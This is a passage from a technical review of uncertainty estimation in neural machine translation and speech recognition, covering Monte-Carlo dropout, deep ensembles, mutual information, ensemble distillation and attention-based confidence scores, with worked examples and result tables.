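| Mean with dropout (D-TP) | −0.592 | −0.685 | 0.093 |

In a single pass, the model was practically as confident on the unfamiliar sentences as on the familiar ones. Dropout lowered the probabilities of both groups, but lowered those of the unfamiliar group more, and the difference was statistically significant. These are group averages, so the two groups could still overlap a great deal, and D-TP would then be poor at detecting whether a given sentence is unfamiliar.

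Xiao and colleagues ran a more extreme test on individual sentences. They trained a German-English Transformer on 4.6 million sentence pairs, then gave it 3,000 German sentences mixed with 3,000 Dutch ones. Dutch shares many words with German, but the model had never learned to translate it. BLEUVar, with ten dropout passes, separated the two languages almost cleanly. Depending on output length, the average uncertainty was between 0.15 and 0.28 for German and between 0.48 and 0.70 for Dutch, with the shortest Dutch outputs at the low end.

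A length-adjusted log-probability from ordinary beam search did much worse at this, and so did a rescoring method that used dropout. That method averages the probabilities of the whole sentence and then takes the logarithm, whereas D-TP averages the logarithms. If a sentence has a log-probability of −10 in one pass and −20 in another, D-TP's average is −15, but the logarithm of the average probability is −10.7. The second pass hardly affects the rescoring result, although it is the one that signals low confidence. This may explain why rescoring was less sensitive to unfamiliar input for Xiao and colleagues than for Fomicheva and colleagues.

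Dutch input is an easy case. The model's output contained strings like "bankrbankrbankr", which a reader would notice without any score, and Xiao and colleagues say they weren't trying to build a language detector. In a more realistic test, with a model trained on only 284,000 pairs of news commentary, BLEUVar beat the beam search score by a wide margin on both news and European Parliament proceedings.

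Dropout's advantage disappeared when training data was plentiful and the test text was familiar. For an English-German model trained on the full 4.6 million pairs and tested on news, the beam search score was as good as the dropout scores or slightly better, even with five times as many passes. When Xiao and colleagues cut the training data to 50,000 or 100,000 pairs, the dropout scores were better again. This fits the theory that dropout measures what the model has not learned. D-TP also helped in the English-German test by Fomicheva and colleagues, although their model was trained on 23.7 million pairs. They had chosen English source sentences that shared little vocabulary with the training data, so the test text may have been less familiar than the size of the training set suggests.

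### Why variance helped back-translation

Variance had looked much better a year earlier, when Wang and colleagues used confidence in two ways to limit the damage from faulty back-translated pairs. A confidence score for the whole sentence set the weight of the pair in training, and a score for each word of the machine-translated source reduced the attention that the new model paid to doubtful words. They compared four ways to compute confidence, with 20 dropout passes for the last three, on Chinese-English development data:

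| Confidence measure | BLEU of the new model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None, all artificial pairs count fully | 46.23 | |
| Probability, one pass | 45.41 | −0.82 |
| Mean probability with dropout | 45.22 | −1.01 |
| Variance with dropout | 46.77 | +0.54 |
| Variance divided by mean | 47.05 | +0.82 |

So the mean did harm here and variance helped, although the mean had been the best sign of translation quality for Fomicheva and colleagues. They took this to show an essential difference between the two tasks, which is probably part of the explanation. A training pair can have a low probability because it contains rare words, and such pairs can be especially useful for training the new model, whereas an editor looking for bad translations has no reason to protect them.

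The formulas also suggest a simpler explanation. Fomicheva and colleagues used the average log-probability per token, whereas Wang and colleagues used the raw probability of the whole sentence. A 20-token sentence with an average log-probability of −0.5 has a raw probability of about 0.00005, and a weight that small removes the pair from training almost entirely. The model trained without any artificial pairs had a BLEU score of 45.05, not far below the two results in the table that used probability as the weight.

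Variance has the opposite effect. The variance of such a small probability is even smaller, so the weight, (1 − variance)², stays above 0.999. Dividing the variance by the mean changes little as long as the probability is small in every pass. If Wang and colleagues applied the formulas as published, the variance-based measures gave nearly all long sentences almost full weight, good or bad. Most of the benefit must then have come from the scores for single words, whose probabilities are large enough to vary noticeably. Their breakdown of the gains for the combined measure supports this. Sentence weights alone added 0.19 BLEU, word scores alone added 0.75, and both together added 0.82.

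The switch to logarithms also matters for D-Combo. Wang and colleagues subtract variance divided by mean from one, while the formula printed by Fomicheva and colleagues inverts this ratio. Correcting the inversion would not have fixed the score, because a log-probability is negative and grows in magnitude as the output becomes less likely. Dividing the variance by it therefore makes improbable translations look more stable than they are. In the invented example, the stable bad translation would then rank first.

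Whatever the reason, using the word and sentence scores in back-translation raised BLEU from 27.04 to 28.28 on the combined English-German test sets. A supervised estimator trained on 25,000 corrected translations reached 28.18.

### Is the noise a posterior?

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that MC dropout is not Bayesian, at least not in a useful sense. Dropout can only switch each weight between its trained value and zero, so the ten-weight model in one of their examples has 1,024 possible versions. None of these was the function that had generated the data, so the dropout distribution gave that function a probability of zero, unlike the smoother approximations they tested. The distribution also has many peaks even when the true posterior has one, and the design of dropout, rather than the data, determines where they are.

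This objection to the Bayesian reading seems right, but it matters less for confidence scores than it might seem. A handful of separately trained models would also almost certainly miss the true weights, yet people find ensembles useful. An editor who sorts translations by D-TP needs bad translations to lose more probability under noise than good ones, and we can tell whether they do from the correlations above, without appealing to a posterior.

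A related objection is that the dropout distribution does not narrow as data accumulates, as a posterior should. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that the distribution is the same whether the network learns from one copy of a data set or many. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020) analyzes the simplest case, a single-layer network that learns to predict one number, and finds that the spread depends on the dropout rate, the size of the network and the size of the number, but not on the amount of data.

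In that case, the spread of the predictions depends on the dropout rate and the number of weights. Suppose that the observations average 50 and the network adds up ten equal weights. At a dropout rate of 0.3, the weights that minimise the expected squared error give predictions with a standard deviation of about 10. At a rate of 0.1, the standard deviation is about 5. With a hundred weights and a rate of 0.3, it is about 3. These figures are the same whether there are ten observations or ten million.

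Larger networks may be less sensitive to the dropout rate. When Gal and Ghahramani fitted networks with several layers to atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements, rates of 0.1 and 0.2 led to different uncertainty early in training but almost the same uncertainty by the end. *Concrete Dropout* (2017) introduces a variant that learns the rate during training instead of leaving it to the developer. In a reinforcement learning task, the variant's uncertainty fell as the amount of data increased.

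The translation studies used fixed dropout rates, typically 0.1 or 0.3. This is tolerable for ranking the outputs of one model, since the rate and the amount of training data are the same for every sentence. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) similarly reports that, outside translation, dropout squeezed uncertainty estimates into a narrow range, which might be good enough for relative scores but was unsatisfactory for absolute ones. A D-Var of 0.02 from one translation model may therefore not mean the same as 0.02 from another, and a threshold chosen for one dropout rate needs checking before it is used with a different one.

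### How many passes are enough

Fomicheva and colleagues found very little improvement on their development data beyond 10 passes, although they used 30 for the published results. Fomicheva, Specia and Guzmán saw the same levelling off for similarity between translations, in both Estonian-English and English-Czech. For D-TP, this happens because the random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of passes, from about a third of the pass-to-pass spread at 10 passes to just under a fifth at 30. If that spread is small compared with the differences between translations, the extra precision hardly changes their ranking.

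Estimating the variance takes more passes than estimating the mean. *Early-Exit and Instant Confidence Translation Quality Estimation* (2025) applied dropout to a learned quality estimator, rather than to a translation model, and used the variance to predict how far the estimator's ratings were from human ratings. The correlation was 0.20 with two passes, 0.27 with five, 0.30 with ten, and 0.33 with either fifty or a hundred. According to the paper, even the lower numbers of passes require too much computation for many uses.

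It also found that dropout made the estimator's own ratings worse, because it stops part of the information from getting through the network. The usual remedy is to produce the actual result in one extra pass with dropout off and use the noisy passes only for the confidence score. Rescoring with D-TP already works this way, but when Xiao and colleagues used BLEUVar, they returned the dropout translation that agreed best with all the others instead of the ordinary output.

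### Models without dropout, and newer tests

If a network has no dropout layers, every pass gives the same result. Developers can insert dropout after training, but the derivation by Gal and Ghahramani applies to networks that were trained with it. A network trained without dropout may lose much of its ability when units are removed, on easy sentences as well as hard ones, and the scores would then mainly reflect this loss of ability. Sampling several translations from the intact model works for any network, but it measures something else because the weights stay the same and only the choice of words varies. Two equally good wordings therefore add to the spread as much as gaps in the model's knowledge do.

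There are few recent tests of dropout on encoder-decoder models. In one of them, by Flores and colleagues, dropout-based scores did best on news summaries. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (2025) includes the mean and variance under dropout among its scores for single words, and applies them to newer multilingual translation models such as the 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB.

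Temperature scaling can also improve calibration, with much less computation than Monte-Carlo dropout. It divides a model's scores by one constant, fitted on held-out examples, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. *UAT-LITE* (Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on text classifiers based on BERT. Dropout improved calibration over the unmodified model, but temperature scaling improved it more, with a single pass per input. Unlike sequence-to-sequence models, those classifiers have no decoder and choose from a few fixed labels. Temperature scaling also leaves the model's first choice unchanged and applies the same correction to every input, so it cannot detect that a particular sentence is about a topic missing from the training data.

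## Ensembles and the disagreement between their members

Every network that Monte-Carlo dropout samples is a thinned version of the same trained model. A deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed in 2017, consists of several complete models instead. Its members share one design and one training set, but they start from different random weights and see the training examples in different orders, so they end up with different weights. The members tend to give similar probabilities on sentences like those in the training data, because they all learned from the same examples, but their probabilities can diverge on unfamiliar sentences.

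When an ensemble translates, every member computes probabilities for the next token at each step, and beam search uses the averages. The members' individual probabilities can still be compared, and Malinin and Gales used them to estimate data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty separately.

### Splitting the entropy

Suppose that an ensemble has two members and that only two words are in the running for the next token. One member gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9. The averages are 0.5 and 0.5, with an entropy of 0.693. This entropy of the average is the total uncertainty. Each member on its own is fairly confident, with an entropy of only 0.325, and the mean of the members' entropies is the expected data uncertainty. The remaining 0.368 is the mutual information, which serves as the estimate of knowledge uncertainty:

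total uncertainty = expected data uncertainty + mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing which member a token came from reduces the uncertainty about that token. The two words are equally likely when the member is unknown, and knowing the member lowers the entropy from 0.693 to 0.325.

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Total uncertainty | Data uncertainty | Mutual information |
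|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

If both members give 0.5 and 0.5, the average is the same as before, but the mutual information is zero. We would expect this when the choice is between "a fish" and "the fish", where every well-trained model should be uncertain. A score that uses only the averaged probabilities is the same in both cases, and a single model can't distinguish them either.

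### Two other measures of disagreement

Mutual information can also be written in terms of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q), which measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p. It is zero when the two are equal and becomes large when q gives a low probability to something that p makes likely. Swapping p and q usually changes the result, so there are several ways to compare an ensemble's members:

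- Mutual information is the average of KL(member‖ensemble average).
- Expected pairwise divergence is the average of KL(member‖other member).
- Reverse mutual information, which Malinin and Gales introduced, is the average of KL(ensemble average‖member).

In the example with 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence between the two members is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9) = 1.758 in either direction. The expected pairwise divergence also includes each member paired with itself, where the divergence is zero, so it is (1.758 + 1.758 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.879. Reverse mutual information is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511. This always equals the expected pairwise divergence minus the mutual information, which here is 0.879 − 0.368.

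Only mutual information fits the split of total uncertainty into two parts. It also has an upper limit, the logarithm of the number of members, which is 0.693 for two members and 2.30 for ten. Reverse mutual information has no upper limit, so a single member can make it very large by giving almost no probability to a token that the ensemble as a whole favours.

### From tokens to sentences

The same definitions apply to whole outputs, but calculating the measures exactly would require the probability of every possible output. Malinin and Gales therefore estimate them from a few outputs, either random samples or beam-search candidates, and divide each measure by the output's length.

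They estimate total uncertainty in two ways. One uses the ensemble's probability for the tokens in the output. When there is only one output, this estimate is the negative length-normalised log-probability. The other averages the entropy over the whole vocabulary at each position, so it also takes into account the tokens the ensemble did not choose.

Knowledge uncertainty is harder to estimate. Mutual information requires outputs sampled from each member separately, so it needs additional decoding. Malinin and Gales also approximate it from the ensemble's joint outputs, but the approximation does not converge to the true value as they use more outputs. Reverse mutual information is an average over the ensemble's joint outputs, which are already available. For a single output, it is the ensemble's log-probability minus the members' average log-probability, with the result divided by the output's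 length.

Suppose one member of a two-member ensemble gives each token in a two-token output a probability of 0.9, and the other gives each 0.1. The average is 0.5 for each token, so the ensemble's log-probability for the output is −1.386. The members' log-probabilities are −0.211 and −4.605, with a mean of −2.408. The ensemble's log-probability is higher than this mean by 1.022, or 0.511 per token.

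Beam search finds each candidate only once, whereas random sampling would return likely outputs more often, so the candidates need weights. Malinin and Gales make these proportional to probability, adjusted by a temperature. Raising the temperature makes the weights more equal. If two candidates have log-probabilities of −2 and −7, their weights are 0.993 and 0.007 at a temperature of 1, and 0.62 and 0.38 at a temperature of 10.

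Ensembles can also differ in whether they average the members' probabilities for the whole output or for each token. In the two-token example, the members' probabilities for the whole output are 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41. Averaging at each token gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The results differ because averaging whole sequences assumes that a single member produced every token. The member that gave the first token 0.9 therefore counts nine times as much as the other when predicting the second token, which gets 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 instead of 0.5.

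Whole-sequence averaging is the version that matches the definitions of sentence-level uncertainty, but token averaging gave better output. Malinin and Gales trained ten large Transformers for English-German, ten for English-French, and six speech recognition models on 960 hours of audiobooks:

| Test | Single model | Ensemble, token average | Ensemble, sequence average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-German news, BLEU | 28.8 | 30.1 | 29.9 |
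| English-French news, BLEU | 45.4 | 46.5 | 46.3 |
| Clean audiobooks, word error rate | 5.6% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Difficult audiobooks, word error rate | 14.7% | 11.3% | 12.6% |

Token averaging may suit beam search better because beam search also proceeds token by token. Most of the gain came from the first four to six models in translation and the first two or three in speech.

Token averaging also gave better uncertainty scores, but Malinin and Gales could not explain why. Sequence averaging worsened mutual information the most, possibly because the members' weights become very uneven in long outputs. If one member gives every token a probability of 0.9 and another gives every token 0.8, the first has more than ten times the weight of the second after 20 tokens. The average is then almost the same as the first member's prediction, so subtracting the members' mean entropy from the average's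 entropy no longer measures disagreement.

### Finding errors

To test whether the scores could find bad outputs, Malinin and Gales used the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0% for a useless score and 100% for a perfect one. These are the results with token averaging, computed from the best output alone:

| Test data | Log-probability | Average entropy | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information |
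|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audiobooks | 65.9% | 61.2% | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| Difficult audiobooks | 71.7% | 68.8% | 67.4% | 64.8% |
| Meetings | 66.8% | 57.2% | 54.2% | 63.5% |
| English-German news | 45.8% | 28.1% | 27.3% | 28.9% |
| English-French news | 39.0% | 25.9% | 29.8% | 32.4% |

The ensemble's log-probability, an estimate of total uncertainty, performed best on every test set, ahead of the disagreement scores. This makes sense because an output can be wrong when the input is ambiguous as well as when the model lacks knowledge, and disagreement scores measure only the lack of knowledge. If a recording is too noisy to distinguish "ship" from "sheep", every member may give both words 0.5. The mutual information is then zero, but the transcript will be wrong half the time.

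Average entropy did much worse than log-probability on translation. Malinin and Gales attribute this to the many acceptable words at each position, which raise the entropy without showing anything about the words in the output. However, the two measures did about equally well on average when Fomicheva and colleagues compared them with human ratings. Part of the gap may therefore come from BLEU, which supplied the quality labels in the first comparison and rewards the wording that translators choose most often.

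For speech, Malinin and Gales also tried to find individual wrong tokens. They did not attempt this for translation, where comparison with a reference would mark many valid words as errors. The table shows average precision:

| Recordings | Share of tokens wrong | Log-probability of the token | Entropy | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information at the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audiobooks | 3.8% | 36.3% | 34.7% | 32.7% | 33.4% |
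| Difficult audiobooks | 10.2% | 43.3% | 42.4% | 40.9% | 41.5% |
| Meetings | 41.2% | 74.6% | 71.7% | 71.8% | 72.3% |

The last column applies reverse mutual information to the chosen token only, instead of averaging over the vocabulary. This version did better than ordinary reverse mutual information, which reached 27.6% on the clean recordings. Entropy shows that an error is likely at a position, whereas the token's own probability shows whether that token is likely to be the error. Even with the best score, 36.3%, an editor would have to review many correct tokens, since nearly two in three flagged tokens are correct when averaged over the points where an error turns up.

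These tables compare scores within an ensemble, so they do not show how much better an ensemble is at finding errors than a single model. Fomicheva and colleagues made that comparison in 2020 on 400 Estonian sentences, with four Transformers trained from different random starts:

| Method | Correlation with human ratings | Average rating of the translations |
|---|---|---|
| One model, log-probability | 0.482 | 58.9 |
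| One model, mean over dropout passes | 0.526 | 58.9 |
| Ensemble of four, log-probability | 0.538 | 61.2 |
| Mixture of experts, log-probability | 0.449 | 51.2 |

They recommend either the ensemble or dropout, and the gap between the two is too small to justify preferring either as a confidence score. The ensemble has a clearer advantage in translation quality, but it requires four training runs instead of one.

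The mixture of experts is a single system with five components, trained to produce different translations of the same sentence. Averaging over its components did not help. Because they differ by design, the variation between them may reflect wording more than what the system failed to learn.

Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, tested four-member ensembles with minimum Bayes risk decoding, which generates a pool of candidate translations and picks the one most similar, on average, to the others. The average similarity can also serve as a confidence score, with the system abstaining when it is low. On German-English talks, abstaining this way worked well for candidates sampled at random, even with a single Transformer, and ensembles improved the results.

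The single-model score failed completely with candidates from beam search, probably because beam search often returns near-copies of one sentence, which look similar whether the translation is good or bad. Candidates from separately trained models worked best in this setting, where letting each member produce its own candidates was better than averaging the members' token probabilities, which was sometimes unreliable. This seems to conflict with the results of Malinin and Gales, but the scores measure different things, and similarity between candidates is informative only if the members can produce different sentences.

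### Finding unfamiliar input

Knowledge uncertainty was expected to help detect input unlike the training data. Malinin and Gales mixed ordinary test data with unfamiliar data and measured how well uncertainty separated the two, using the area under the ROC curve. A value of 50% is chance, and values below 50% mean that the ensemble was more confident on the unfamiliar input than on the ordinary input.

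For speech recognition, the choice of score hardly mattered. Nearly all the scores reached about 75% on difficult audiobooks, 95% or more on meetings, and almost 100% on French speech. The speaker, the language and the background noise in a recording all give the model clues that something is unusual. Each recording also has only one correct transcript, so there is little data uncertainty to obscure the signal.

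In translation, the scores differed greatly. These results are for the English-German ensemble, using five beam candidates and a temperature of 10:

| Unfamiliar input | Total uncertainty, from log-probabilities | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of audiobooks | 74.1% | 73.2% | 75.0% |
| English news with shuffled tokens | 82.7% | 96.7% | 96.5% |
| French news | 21.7% | 65.2% | 79.6% |
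| German news | 34.9% | 76.1% | 89.2% |

When the ensemble received French, it usually copied the sentence into the output with high confidence. Ott and colleagues had found the same habit in single models and traced it to copied sentences in the training data. All ten members learned from the same data, so all ten picked it up. (For German input, copying is arguably the right response, since the output is supposed to be German.)

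Total uncertainty falls below chance because ordinary English sentences have many good translations. The ensemble has to divide its probability among them, while a copying ensemble has only one obvious next token. An invented example with ten members and two possible tokens shows the effect:

| Input | Members' probabilities for the likelier token | Total uncertainty | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information |
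|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, two good words | 0.5 from all ten | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| French, copying | 0.99 from nine, 0.01 from one | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

Total uncertainty makes the English sentence look more suspicious. The two disagreement scores rank the sentences correctly because they remove the uncertainty that all members share and keep the effect of the one member that does not copy. Reverse mutual information is more sensitive to that member, which gives almost no probability to the token the others expect.

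Much of the advantage of reverse mutual information came from the lower-ranked candidates in the beam. It scored 79.6% on French and 89.2% on German with all five candidates, but 70.9% and 76.0% with only the best one. Presumably, the members agree on the copied sentence but disagree on candidates that start to translate it. A high temperature gives those candidates more weight, which helped in translation but hurt in speech recognition. Malinin and Gales suggest that the other candidates carry useful information in translation because several can be right, whereas in speech recognition all but one are wrong.

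A further experiment confirmed that copying was the problem. Malinin and Gales used forced decoding to give the English-German ensemble a German source sentence with its English translation as the output, which ruled out copying. Average entropy scored 98.3% at separating these pairs from normal ones, but 22.4% when the German sentence was both source and output.

Disagreement cannot always compensate for copying. The English-French ensemble learned from about nine times as much data and was better at recognising French input, at 94.8% with reverse mutual information. But on German input, mutual information fell to 38.9% and even reverse mutual information reached only 67.8%. Malinin and Gales conclude that developers need to eliminate the copying itself.

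They also compared their measures with some that other researchers had used with dropout. One of these, BLEUVar, measures how much the members' translations differ, and it scored 46.8% on French and 36.1% on German. If every member copies the input sentence, the outputs are identical and BLEUVar is zero. Xiao and colleagues had used BLEUVar with dropout to detect Dutch input almost perfectly, but their model produced varied nonsense instead of copying the input.

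Without length normalisation, the variance of the members' log-probabilities reached 89.4% on French. Reverse mutual information reached 79.6% with normalisation and 87.7% without it. Malinin and Gales suggest that a long sentence has more chances to contain a token that the members fail to copy. A simpler explanation may be that the French sentences are longer, averaging 32.1 words compared with 27.0 for the English ones, so any score summed over tokens will tend to be higher for French. Normalisation helped reverse mutual information on German, where the sentences average 28.2 words, and improved the results in almost every other test.

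### Errors that every member shares

The term "knowledge uncertainty" overstates what disagreement between ensemble members measures. If the word *kapenta* was missing from every member's training data, all of them may translate it as "candle" with the same confidence. The mutual information is then zero, although a better-trained model would have translated the word correctly. If the members all make the same uncertain prediction, that uncertainty counts as data uncertainty, even though it comes from a gap in their training.

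Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, divide knowledge uncertainty into a visible and an invisible part. They measure it as a model's loss, the average of −ln p for the token that actually comes next, minus the part that no model could avoid. Averaging the members' predictions removes some of this loss due to missing knowledge. The part removed is visible as disagreement between the members, and the part that remains in the ensemble is invisible.

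Suppose only one word is right and two members give it probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. Their losses are 0.92 and 2.30, with a mean of 1.61. The ensemble averages the two probabilities to 0.25, for a loss of 1.39. Disagreement therefore accounts for 0.22 of the 1.61, or 14%.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how both parts change with model size, using 72 comparisons between public language models and a set of small models they trained. Their fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in parameters reduces the visible part by 17 to 37% and the invisible part by about 32 to 53%, depending on the model family. Disagreement therefore captures a growing share of the avoidable error as models get larger, though the exact share is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of the unavoidable loss. The models were decoder-only and predicted the next token of ordinary text, so the result may not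 carry over to translation.

In their small models, disagreement fell at first as training data was added, then changed little. Critics of Monte-Carlo dropout had objected that its spread doesn't narrow as data accumulates. Evidently, disagreement between separately trained models can also be slow to narrow.

### Cheaper members

An ensemble of ten needs ten times the training, memory and computation per token of a single model. To reduce training, Malinin and Gales built an ensemble from versions of one model saved after each of the last ten passes over the data. Its BLEU for English-German was 29.3, compared with 28.8 for the single model and 30.1 for the full ensemble. Reverse mutual information recognised audiobook transcripts as well as it did with the full ensemble, and shuffled text slightly less well. On French and German input, which all members tend to copy, it was six or seven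 points worse than with the full ensemble.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement between ensemble members shrinks predictably as the members share more of their training before they split. They argue that any method that makes small changes to one trained model will miss some of the uncertainty that separate training would reveal.

Daheim and colleagues' translation results support this. For Transformers trained from scratch, they compared a deep ensemble with four models sampled from a distribution around one trained solution. The sampled models brought no consistent gain over a single model. With beam search on the German-English talks, the best BLEU score was 36.1 for the single model, 36.0 for the sampled models and 38.6 for the deep ensemble. Translation quality rose with the diversity of the members' outputs. When they instead fine-tuned a small part of a 2-billion-parameter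 language model, sampling around one solution scored 20.9 or 21.1 BLEU, almost as good as the deep ensemble's 21.2.

Training ensemble members separately is impractical for larger models, so researchers mostly look for other ways to create them. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) derives its members from a single model and applies the same entropy split to models that answer questions about music. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) creates members by rounding one model's weights to fewer bits. It also repeats a caution from earlier research that a single larger network sometimes provides the same benefits as an ensemble, so a larger network using the same computation would be the fairer baseline.

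*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) estimates uncertainty without any ensemble members. It calculates how strongly the average token probability would respond to small changes in the weights. If the response is large, slightly different models would disagree. The method needs only one backward pass, as used in training, for a whole output, because it assumes that the uncertainty is equally large for every weight and unrelated between weights. Like dropout, though, it covers only models close to a single trained model.

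### Distilling an ensemble into one model

Distillation trains a single model, the student, to imitate an ensemble. Usually the student learns the ensemble's average probabilities, so it can translate about as well as the ensemble but doesn't capture how much the members disagreed. For example, two words have an average probability of 0.5 each if every member gives both words 0.5, but also if half the members give one word a probability of 1 and the other half give the other word a probability of 1.

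Fathullah, Xia and Gales (2023), in *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties*, trained a student to reproduce the spread as well. They modelled the scores that go into the softmax, whereas earlier attempts had modelled the spread of the members' probabilities. Modelling the probabilities is difficult with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, because the many improbable tokens dominate the training signal and the few that matter have little influence.

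For every token in the vocabulary, their student predicts a centre μ and a width σ. Together these describe a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak and long tails. If z is a member's score for the token, training minimises the average over members of

|z − μ| / σ + ln σ

Suppose that five members give a token scores of 1.0, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 3.0. The best μ is their median, 2.0, and the best σ is the average distance from it, 0.44. (Adding the same constant to all of a member's scores would not change its probabilities, so the scores first have to be put on a common scale.)

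To translate, the student uses only the centres of its predicted distributions, which takes a single pass. To estimate uncertainty, it draws several sets of scores from those distributions and turns each set into probabilities. These sets of probabilities serve as the ensemble members, and the entropy split works as before.

The students learned from snapshot ensembles, in which one training run repeatedly raises and lowers the size of its weight updates and saves a copy of the model in each cycle. A snapshot ensemble took 1.5 times as long to train as a single model, compared with five times for five separate models. On English-German news, BLEU was 25.9 for a single Transformer, 26.7 for the deep ensemble of five and 27.1 for the student. The student had 78 million parameters, and the ensemble had 305 million.

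Fathullah and colleagues then tested how well each model distinguished ordinary news from medical text, Reddit posts and Wikipedia articles about Kyoto. In this table of areas under the ROC curve, "disagreement" means mutual information:

| Model | Medical, total | Medical, disagreement | Reddit, total | Reddit, disagreement | Kyoto, total | Kyoto, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Transformer | 47.5% | – | 63.5% | – | 30.6% | – |
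| Deep ensemble | 48.0% | 61.9% | 64.5% | 63.7% | 30.1% | 44.0% |
| Student | 65.1% | 73.1% | 65.1% | 66.8% | 37.8% | 48.8% |
| Deep ensemble with Laplace sampling | 62.5% | 72.1% | 63.8% | 56.1% | 34.8% | 55.4% |

The student did better than the deep ensemble on all three. To find out why, Fathullah and colleagues fitted the same kind of Laplace distribution to the deep ensemble's scores and sampled from that. This closed most of the gap on medical text but made the disagreement score worse on Reddit posts. Much of the student's advantage therefore seems to come from the added random variation rather than from what it learned through distillation. Fathullah and colleagues do not know why the variation helps.

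Several of the scores are below chance, although no one reports any copying here. Fathullah and colleagues point to sentence length. The ensemble became more confident as its outputs grew longer, so it assigned low uncertainty to collections with long sentences, while the student's uncertainty hardly changed with length. This may explain the scores on the Kyoto articles, but it is doubtful for the medical text, which has shorter sentences than the news. Malinin and Gales counted 19.0 English words per sentence in the same medical collection and 27.0 in the news.

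In a larger English-Russian experiment, the student again detected medical and Kyoto text better than the deep ensemble, though the student's BLEU score was 0.1 lower. Both experiments tested only translation quality and the detection of unfamiliar text. They don't show whether a student's scores find bad translations as well as an ensemble's do, since on that task the ensemble's plain log-probability had beaten every measure of disagreement.

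## Attention weights as a sign of quality

An ensemble needs several trained models, and distilling it into a single student takes further training. A translation model already computes attention weights for every translation, so obtaining them requires no extra training or computation. In *Confidence through Attention*, Rikters and Fishel (2017) turned these weights into a confidence score for recurrent translation models, which had only one set of cross-attention weights per output token.

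Suppose that a model translates the Estonian *Kassid söövad kala* correctly as "cats eat fish". These invented weights show how much each output token draws on each source token:

| Output token | *Kassid* | *söövad* | *kala* |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| eat | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| fish | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A bad model translates the same sentence as "the last day":

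| Output token | *Kassid* | *söövad* | *kala* |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| last | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| day | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

Intuitively, a good translation uses each source word about once, and each output word depends on only a few source words. In the bad translation, all three output words depend heavily on *kala*, and the verb gets half the attention it should.

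### Coverage and dispersion

Let αᵢⱼ be the weight that connects output token i to source token j. The coverage deviation penalty compares the total for each of the J source tokens with 1:

CDP = −(1/J) Σⱼ ln(1 + (1 − Σᵢ αᵢⱼ)²)

For the good translation, every total is 1, so the penalty is zero. For the bad one, the logarithms are ln 1.09, ln 1.25 and ln 1.64, which average 0.27, so the score is −0.27. A source word with no attention gets the same penalty as one with a total of 2. Google's engineers had earlier tried a coverage penalty during decoding, but it applied only to words that received too little attention.

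The other two scores measure dispersion, and Rikters and Fishel call them absentmindedness penalties. The output penalty is the average entropy of the rows. For the input penalty, each column first has to be rescaled to add up to 1, and the score is the average entropy of the columns. (The printed formulas give positive entropies, but the published values are negative. The values here are negative too, so that lower always means worse.)

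| Score | Good translation | Bad translation |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage deviation | 0 | −0.27 |
| Output dispersion | −0.64 | −0.93 |
| Input dispersion | −0.64 | −1.07 |
| Total confidence | −1.28 | −2.27 |

Two of their real examples follow the same pattern. One source sentence was about 71 traffic accidents in Latvia, but the model's translation was about the "European Year of Intercultural Dialogue" and had a total score of −5.85. The translation "he was a good man with a broad heart" scored −2.02, and its reference has a kind spirit with a big heart.

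Both penalties have weaknesses that show up even on perfect translations. In the sentence about Lake Tanganyika, the three English words "from Lake Tanganyika" translate one Estonian word, *Tanganjikast*. If the model treats that word as one token and correctly uses it for all three, the token contributes a penalty of ln 5, or 1.61. Rikters and Fishel mention replacing the target of 1 with the number of output words expected from each source word, but they did not try it. The dispersion penalties also depend on sentence length. The highest possible entropy is 2.30 over ten tokens and 3.40 over thirty, so long sentences can score much lower than short ones.

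### Weak agreement with people, better training data

To test the scores, volunteers compared translations from two systems for 200 sentences in each direction between English and Latvian. Rikters and Fishel then counted how often the system with the higher attention score was also the one that people preferred, leaving out ties. Kendall's τ is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by their sum:

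| Translation direction | Coverage | Input dispersion | Output dispersion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-Latvian | 0.099 | 0.074 | 0.123 | 0.086 |
| Latvian-English | −0.012 | −0.153 | −0.200 | −0.153 |

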